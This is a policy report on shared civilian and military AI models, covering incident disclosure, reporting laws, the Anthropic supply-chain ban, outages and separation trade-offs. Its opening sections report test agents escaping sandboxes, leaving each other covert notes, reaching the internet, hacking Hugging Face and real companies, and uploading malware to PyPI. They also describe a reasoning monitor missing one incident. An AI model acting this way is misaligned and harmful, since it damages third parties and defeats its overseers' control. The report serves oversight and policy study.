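### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

Companies can also miss failures in their own records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report describe how the company's models escaped from tests. In May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes on an internal server for software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

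On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning. OpenAI reports that responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI removed their access, closed some of the holes and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to their test questions.

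Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had hacked it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the hack the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the server's failure in early July did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

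OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, found three break-ins within a day, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems had run it within about an hour.

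Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website had the same name. Irregular, the contractor that helped run Anthropic's tests, also helped run this one. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported further cases from its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from the institute about the incident involving its model.

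In these cases, what one organisation published helped others find or understand their own failures. If the first break-in had happened on a classified network, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts in July, and the organisations that Claude broke into might still not know.

### Does a public report apply to the military version?

The Pentagon can read everything the companies publish, including system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests. But someone has to work out whether a reported fault affects the military version, and the companies' reassurances are about their public products.

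OpenAI's models ran without ChatGPT's usual protections. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins, but this does not apply to Claude Gov, because its monitor cannot block anything. OpenAI's result would apply to ChatGPT Mil only if that system has similar instructions and surrounding software.

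A military model that can only summarise documents cannot upload a malicious program, whatever its tendencies. To judge the risk, a Pentagon reviewer needs to know which release the military version came from, what safeguards surround it and what tools it can use.

The reviewer may also have to reopen the case, because a company's first explanation can be wrong. Anthropic at first blamed its break-ins mainly on a misconfigured test environment, and later blamed the models as well. For the later assessment, Anthropic's researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. The model behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

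The assessment also suggests that a military model's failures could go unnoticed even if another model monitors its reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on the transcripts. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

The Pentagon has few people for this kind of review. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Other Pentagon staff and contractors also test models, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match its move from one classified supplier to eight.

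### The federal response

On 4 August, White House staff met AI companies to discuss a new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says agencies would use a classified benchmark to test models with strong hacking abilities before their wider release. The government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before that release, according to Semafor. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials will share the details only with participating companies.

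Such a review could catch a dangerous model before the public or the Pentagon gets it. But as described, it covers hacking ability before release, so it would not report faults that users discover later. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that critics in Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". An official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said the administration had not changed its focus on innovation after the incidents and did not want "bureaucrats to define this space".

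Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil five days after OpenAI published its full account, which was the most visible change for military users. The Pentagon did not necessarily ignore the account. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company may have briefed officials privately, as its contract allows. But OpenAI's post does not mention military customers, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained whether the findings affect ChatGPT Mil.

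### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains covered, although armed forces may use it for military work outside the Act's rules. The Act therefore covers the public version of ChatGPT in Europe but would not cover a version sold only to a European army.

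The Act's military exclusion refers to systems, while a separate part regulates the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A lawyer could argue that this duty still applies when a shared base model fails inside a military system. Even if a court agreed, the developer could report only what it knew about.

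The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to classify under this rule because they began in simulated exercises and ended on real systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the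 behaviour of OpenAI's agents met that standard.

SB 53 has its own gap for military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, so another developer or a Pentagon tester could not look them up.

US defence rules focus on security. A standard contract clause gives suppliers 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect defence information or the systems that hold it. The clause would cover the theft of military data from OpenAI, but probably not a model that broke into Hugging Face from a research computer, and certainly not a bad translation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on Pentagon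 use of AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but that ban is based on where a model comes from, not how it fails.

Trump's June memorandum is the closest thing to a Pentagon rule on AI incidents. It defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include unintentional malfunctions, but its public text never uses the term again. Trump ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", by early September, along with a classified annex. The public text does not require anyone to tell a supplier or the public about a failure. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the memorandum names no office responsible for ensuring the technology is reliable and directs no money to that work.

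Two Senate bills would require more from suppliers, though neither is law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, counts deceptive behaviour and "unauthorized autonomous action" as incidents if the Pentagon did not already know of them. Companies would have 72 hours to report thefts and seven days to report dangerous behaviour, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill with similar deadlines for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

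Under the October bill, the seven days would start when a company discovers that a problem is material. An OpenAI team saw agents misusing the server in late May, but the company's leaders did not grasp what it meant until July. OpenAI could argue that the seven days did not start until July. A stricter rule would start the count when any employee first saw the behaviour, but it could overwhelm the Pentagon with trivial reports.

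Other proposals would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, or let companies warn each other about loss of control without breaking antitrust law, according to Capitol Releases. Under all these duties and proposals, companies inform governments or each other. None of them would require the Pentagon to tell Anthropic or OpenAI that a model had failed in the field.

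### What aviation does with embarrassing reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to prevent this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not send their reports to the agency that can punish them. NASA's analysts can call whoever filed a report for details. They then remove anything that could identify that person, add the report to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, and it generally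 waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system for military AI would need an office whose staff can read classified records but cannot buy models or run operations. It would also need a promise like the FAA's, so that analysts can report mistakes without risking punishment and no one can use a supplier's questions about a fault as evidence of disloyalty.

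Suppose an analyst gives the model a table of 300 buildings and it attaches some descriptions to the wrong rows. The report to the supplier could contain:

- the release, and whether the fault seems to be in the weights, the filters or the tools
- the kind of input, such as a table with more than 200 rows
- what the model did wrong, and roughly how often
- a harmless example that reproduces the fault, such as an invented list of shops

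It would leave out the buildings, the place, the date, the unit and the purpose of the work. The supplier does not need these details to find the fault, which could just as easily mix up rows in a pharmacist's stock list.

A shared base model makes such reports easier to disguise. The office could first try the list of shops on the public chatbot. If the chatbot makes the same mistake, the office can send the supplier an ordinary bug report that reveals nothing about military use. If it doesn't, the military adaptation may have caused the fault, or the invented example may leave out whatever triggered it.

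Some faults are harder to describe safely. A report about errors in a rare dialect could reveal whom the United States is listening to. The office could hold such reports for a few months and send them in batches with others, but the public model would keep the fault in the meantime. Officials might also want to keep a fault secret because an opponent's model has it too. US agencies already face that choice with ordinary software, and they use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work.

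Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how common a fault is, because many people never file one. A strike that kills children would call for an investigation, as an air crash does, rather than a confidential report. The investigators could still tell the supplier whether the model's output contributed to the strike and, if so, what kind of error the model made, without naming the target.

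## How do bans, outages and attacks on one side interrupt the other?

Civilian and military users can both lose access to a working model if a government bans its supplier, a data centre fails, or an enemy bombs the data centre. The best-documented case began when Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Within a week, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended its staff's access to Claude.

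### From a Pentagon contract to Veterans Affairs

On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. The Pentagon, whose complaint had started the dispute, could therefore keep using Claude longer than agencies that were not part of it. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

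The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed what the agencies did next from their internal messages and public announcements.

| Agency | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | 28 February |
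| Treasury | Announced an end to all use of Anthropic's products, and removed the models by the end of the week | 2 March |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude, and told staff to look for alternatives | About 2 March |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | About the same time |

The two banned uses had little to do with veterans' health care or reactor licensing. The agencies responsible for that work were affected because they used the same supplier as the Pentagon. A completely separate military model would not have protected them, since Trump's order covered everything Anthropic made.

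Hegseth's formal designation did not cause these withdrawals either. Anthropic received it only on 4 March. The law the district court examined also lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier only from sensitive national security systems, and gives him no power over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

Even so, defence companies whose products used Claude quickly began reviewing their reliance on it, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The company told the district court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Anthropic had to show it was being harmed when it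 made that forecast, but the government did not dispute that contractors were reconsidering.

The government later defended a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers conceded in district court that Pentagon contractors could use Claude for any work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as an ordinary tool for writing software for a national security system. By then, companies had spent weeks planning around the broader ban.

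Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's models. Agencies that relied on the GSA's platform had gone without Claude for five weeks.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
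|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

In August, Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

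The evidence included an email about their draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought instead that officials were making a public example of the company while privately remaining willing to buy from it.

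A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

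The two courts applied different laws, so one designation could be unlawful and the other lawful. Their disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies can use it.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. He expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

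### Who should bear the cost of a mistake?

The Pentagon can argue that keeping an untrustworthy supplier is a worse mistake than excluding a trustworthy one. A military operation could fail in the first case, while in the second the company loses money and staff have to learn another model. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime.

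Government lawyer Eric Hamilton said in March that the government feared Anthropic would not just object to an operation but "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Thayer, the AFPI lawyer who supported the Pentagon, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on.

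Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move away from it. The government had used Claude for two years under the restrictions it later called dangerous, and had granted the company a security clearance in that time. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

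Henderson, the dissenting judge, had already called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If she was right to warn that other suppliers could be designated too, a dispute over a military contract could endanger the civilian business of any company that sells to both markets.

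The argument about unequal mistakes is persuasive for software that helps plan air strikes, but it does not explain why Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, since no military operation depended on that department's copy.

### How a consumer model's jailbreak reached the NSA

In June 2026, an order prompted by worries about commercial models interrupted work at the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and its consumer version, Fable 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

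Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gave another reason for the export limits. A person familiar with the matter told him that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

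The NSA already had an earlier version of Mythos. After the June order, some of its analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, two people told the website Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of the two people said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

The order was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, but it also seems to have affected the NSA's red teams, who break into the government's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. An unnamed official told The Economist's defence editor that these teams no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defensive security work.

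The suspension also frustrated businesses across the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give "certain trusted partners" access to Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune. The public had been without the model for about two and a half weeks.

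Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to the German broadcaster DW.

A copy of Claude Gov on a classified network is better protected against this kind of interruption. Because the network is isolated, Anthropic cannot switch the copy off, and it keeps running when the company withdraws the public model. Officials could still order staff to stop using it, but they could also exempt urgent work. The same isolation keeps safety fixes from reaching the copy automatically.

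### Shared hosting

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and try to keep a failure in one region from spreading to the others. Amazon and Microsoft have separate regions for the US government, some for unclassified work and others for secret work. For unclassified work, Google also offers an option that uses software to keep government data separate within its ordinary commercial data centres.

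How exposed a government user is to a failure of the public service depends on where its model runs.

| Deployment | Where the model runs | Would an outage of the public service interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded copy of Llama | Computers that the government controls | No |
| Claude Gov on a classified network | Government or contractor systems that Anthropic cannot reach | No |
| OpenAI's models on classified networks | The cloud, with filters that OpenAI says it updates itself | Possibly, if the same faulty update went to both |
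| Models on GenAI.mil | Cloud services for unclassified military work, at sites that are not public | Possibly, if both depend on the same control software |
| A commercial model used by a civilian agency | Often the same service that ordinary customers use | Probably |

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers failed for about four hours. OpenAI's engineers had installed new monitoring software, which overloaded the systems that coordinate the company's servers. By then, federal agencies could also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud, which did not run on those servers, so the fault should not have affected that service. This is an inference from how the two services were set up, since OpenAI's explanation was about its own products.

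Separate regions do not protect against a fault in software that controls all of them. In June 2025, Google sent out a policy update with some fields accidentally left blank. The update reached Google's regions around the world within seconds and crashed the program that checks whether each request is allowed, which disrupted many Google cloud services for hours. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini six months later, so it was not running during the outage. A similar fault could interrupt both public and military Gemini if the same program checks requests to both.

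In an invented example, a public and a military service are each unavailable for 18 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for about two minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a shared region or control software, both will be down together for about nine hours.

Even so, outages in the same week, like those at Microsoft 365 and the NSA in November 2026, need not have a common cause.

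The public could also lose service because the military needs the computers, even if no system has failed. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government make companies fill defence orders before commercial ones. If the government applied it to computing power during a war, a supplier with too few chips might have to slow down or suspend its consumer chatbot.

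### Can a shared data centre be a lawful target?

The main rule is in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. An attacker may target an object only if it meets two conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

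The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts this definition and interprets it broadly enough to include some objects that sustain a war effort.

A data centre that runs a model for selecting targets can meet the first condition through its use, even if most of its servers do civilian work, such as helping students with essays. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on it is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

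Civilian staff killed in the building clearly count as civilian harm. Most lawyers would also count foreseeable deaths elsewhere, for example if a hospital lost the software it needs to treat patients. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data counts when nobody is hurt.

The second condition may be harder to meet, because cloud companies can often move work to another site. NATO bombed Serbia's state television building in Belgrade in April 1999, partly on the grounds that it was part of a military communications network. The attack killed 16 people, and the station was broadcasting again within hours. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the UN war crimes tribunal accepted that disrupting military communications was a lawful aim, but noted that a single strike could not disable such a network. Destroying one of several interchangeable data centres might likewise bring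 little military advantage.

A consumer data centre does not become a target merely because it runs the same model as the military. If the military runs its own copy of the weights on an isolated network, destroying the public servers would not stop that copy. The attacker could argue that the supplier was training the next military release at the data centre, but the advantage from destroying it would then be much less definite, because the armed forces would not be affected until the release was due and the supplier might be able to train it elsewhere.

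An attack is more dangerous to civilian services when they share a building with military ones. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to keep civilians and civilian property away from military targets as far as feasible, and separate cloud regions for government are one way to do that. These regions protect civilians only if the enemy knows which buildings the military uses, and governments have good reasons to keep that secret. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a normally civilian building is civilian, but an enemy who knows that some commercial data centres serve the military may not apply that presumption to all of them.

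### Which routes have the best evidence?

The evidence is by far the best for the ban on Anthropic, because a federal judge had the agencies' own messages and the government did not dispute what the agencies had done. The evidence for the June withdrawal is next best. Anthropic itself announced the loss to its customers, but accounts of what happened inside the NSA come from anonymous sources.

Technical outages rank third. Companies have explained several public outages in detail, but most military systems have secret layouts, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a failure reached those systems. Physical attack ranks last because the argument that an attack on one side would interrupt the other relies on treaty law and on guesses about which buildings civilian and military users share.

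## Should civilian and military models be kept separate?

Keeping civilian and military models separate can help protect against a defective release or an opponent who practices attacks on a public chatbot. How much it helps depends on how different the two models are. If the same company makes both, separating them would not protect either side from a ban on that company.

The table compares five arrangements. Judgements marked E rest on experiments or documented cases, and those marked R rest on reasoning alone. "Frontier" means as capable as the best models on sale.

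| Arrangement | Joint failure | Exposure to attack | Speed of fixes | Knowledge of incidents | Capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, different access | Highest (R) | Highest: opponents can rehearse on the same weights (R) | Fast on a shared service, slow on an isolated network (R) | Good if the supplier sees both uses (R) | Frontier, but with many refusals (E) | Lowest (R) |
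| Military variant of a public base | High (E) | High (E) | Slow: each release needs adapting and testing (E) | Poor if the supplier can't see military use (E) | Close to the public model (E) | Low (R) |
| Separate base models from one company | Medium (E) | Medium (R) | Slow: the company has two models to repair (R) | Poor if the supplier can't see military use (R) | Depends on spending on the second model (R) | High (R) |
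| Government-only model | Low, but not zero (R) | Lowest while the weights stay secret (R) | Depends on the government's own engineers (R) | Full for the government, which learns less from public faults (R) | Probably behind the frontier (R) | Highest (R) |
| Several vendors side by side | Smaller failures, more often (R) | High, with more targets (R) | Slow, but staff can switch models (E) | Scattered across companies (R) | Frontier, with a choice of strengths (R) | Medium: every vendor's releases need testing (R) |

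Only eight of the 30 entries are based on evidence. Five concern military variants, which researchers can imitate with open models and a court has described in detail. The entries for a government-only model are the least certain, because no government appears to have published results for a large language model trained from scratch for its own forces. An armed force can also combine arrangements, for example, using a variant of ChatGPT for paperwork and a government-only model for choosing targets.

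### The case for separation

Khlaaf and colleagues make the fullest case for separate models but do not demand them. They recommend that policymakers first find out whether developers can make military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect sensitive intelligence.

One argument for keeping the models separate is that military engineering normally requires traceability, a record of where every part came from. A company can't provide that record for a model that learned from web pages whose authors are unknown and from answers that poorly documented outside workers wrote or rated.

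A government-only model would have much the same problem as commercial models, because there is too little military text to train a general model. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces, which came to about 107 million tokens, or fragments of text, after filtering. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the Chinese model they adapted, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times as many. Even with classified archives a thousand times larger than this collection, a government would still need text from the public web.

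A military that trained its own model could at least record which pages it used and vet the people who rated the model's answers, but it could also ask a commercial supplier for such records. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, written for the Naval Postgraduate School, US Navy officer Courtney (2026) proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would list a model's training data, its training history, every outside model it builds on and the results of simulated attacks. The traceability argument for separation would be much stronger if every commercial supplier refused to reveal that much.

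The argument that models inherit weaknesses from a shared base has better experimental support. But jailbreaks also transfer between unrelated models, though less reliably, so a separate base would make attacks harder without ruling them out.

Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can learn from the public models that military systems are built on, without breaking into the Pentagon. A separate military model would not stop this. It would preserve an advantage only if it were better than any model available to the public, and the government would have to pay for that lead.

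Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on defence safety engineering standards. Under the US military's standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers should eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risks, and the standard defines how much risk is acceptable. They argue that foundation models in defence should have to meet such thresholds like any other system. They also reject average human performance as a substitute threshold, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

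This argument is persuasive, but it supports using narrow systems more than it supports keeping civilian and military models separate. Engineers know what a program that plans fuel deliveries should do, so they can test whether its errors stay within a stated limit. They can't do the same for a model that answers any question, whoever owns it.

### The case for sharing

The main argument for using the same models in civilian and military work is that companies have already paid for the best ones. Dahlgren wrote in 2024 that industry leaders had spent tens of billions of dollars to develop and deploy their models. A government that trained its own would have to keep spending to keep up.

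Even moving from one commercial model to another is hard. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that eight months after Trump's ban, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Michael had told reporters in September that the transition had "been great", though he was defending his own department's decision. Toh and Mullins see the episode as a sign of dependence and trace that dependence to decades of privatisation in military technology. They and the supporters of sharing can both be right, because the better commercial models are, the harder it will be for the Pentagon to leave them.

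Sharing a model also lets the military benefit when the public runs into faults. In mid-2025, about 750 million people a week were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages, according to figures that FitzGerald and colleagues cite. The Air Force's own chatbot, NIPRGPT, had 700,000 users before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. If a fault appeared in one message in a hundred million, ChatGPT's users would encounter it about 26 times a day. NIPRGPT's users would encounter it about once every six weeks if they all wrote as often as ChatGPT's users. Sharing doesn't provide this benefit for faults that only military work triggers, and it helps little if nobody recognises the fault or passes on the fix.

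If the civilian and military models share a foundation, one group of safety researchers can also study both. Once they have worked out why the civilian model deceives its testers, they know what to look for in the military one. If the models were unrelated, they would have to start again with the second.

A small, secret model might also get less testing. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence about its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute caught one of them taking unauthorised actions. Outsiders could examine a secret government model this way only if officials let them. Otherwise the Pentagon's own testers would have to do it, and Courtney found weaknesses in how they work. Each armed service decides what counts as sufficient evidence, and one service's certification carries no formal weight with another. As of April 2026, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI did not require simulated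 attacks, so a model could pass every required test and still be easy to fool. These weaknesses also affect the testing of military variants, but outsiders may at least have examined the base model.

### Military models that already exist

EdgeRunner 20B, the military version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, can run on a laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 on combat skills, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three settings for how much the models reason before answering. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better than GPT-5 in three of these 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two.

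The other seven comparisons were statistical ties, but the tests may have been too small to reveal a difference. On the 142-question cyber test, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, and the result still counted as a tie. In battlefield medicine at the highest setting, it made about 70% more errors, which is a serious weakness in a model for medics. The company that sells the model also designed the tests and keeps them secret, although US military staff can ask to audit them. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so matching it does not mean matching the models that the Pentagon was installing a year later.

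Park and colleagues got a less favourable result for small models. They trained Salute-LLM, based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on US military documents and defence news.

| Model | Defence questions, multiple choice | Defence questions, written answers (out of 100) | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (ordinary public version) | 77.3% | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Salute-LLM | 86.0% | 64.5 | 64.7 |
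| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 | 82.4 |

Military training closed about half of Salute-LLM's gap to GPT-5 on defence questions, but hardly any of the gap on general ones. The test may favour Salute-LLM, because the researchers generated the test questions in much the same way as the training examples. They also removed questions that GPT-5 classified as invalid, which may favour GPT-5. A South Korean defence company, Hanwha Systems, paid for most of the work, but the researchers do not intend the model for real operations.

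Military training probably helps small models more than large ones, which have less room to improve. In Johns and colleagues' test on the laws of war, the models that trailed the leading commercial ones were mostly small open models.

EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM are military variants of models with public weights. They are separate from ChatGPT and Claude, but an opponent can still download the models they are based on.

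Smack Technologies, a Texas start-up co-founded by Marine special operations veterans, has moved further away from commercial models. Its planning system, Omega, combines small models for particular military tasks with conventional planning algorithms, whose answers are repeatable and explainable. It sometimes uses another company's language model in a narrow role. In *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (DefenseScoop, 2026), founder Andy Markoff says that Omega keeps working when communications fail, and that engineers can retrain one small model without changing the rest. If this is true, a fix to Omega would not require adopting a whole new model, as a fix to Claude does. US Special Operations Command signed a prototype agreement worth up to $7.5 million. Smack has not published a comparison of Omega with a commercial model.

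Small local models can also be cheaper. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that, at 2025 prices, asking a cloud model 25 ordinary questions every working day would cost about $249 per user a year. If each request instead started a multi-step task, such as researching an intelligence briefing, the cost would rise to $6,273. For the three million people GenAI.mil is meant to serve, that would be about $750 million a year for ordinary questions or $19 billion for multi-step tasks. A local model has no per-question charge, but the estimate leaves out the cost of hardware, testing and the company's more than 40 training runs.

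NIPRGPT cost little to run. The Air Force still shut it down in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, after describing it as a "pathfinder" that had collected useful data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army kept its own tool, CamoGPT, and that the Coast Guard continued to improve its tool, Ask Hamilton. The Pentagon wanted one platform for everyone, so the closure does not show that NIPRGPT worked badly.

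For general office work, these results give the Pentagon little reason to pay for a separate model. The case for separate models is stronger for narrow tasks in which an error could kill someone. Engineers can hold a narrow system to a defined standard, and a system that runs locally keeps working after an attack on a data centre. No one yet knows whether such systems make fewer dangerous errors than commercial models.

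### Keeping a shared model but limiting the harm

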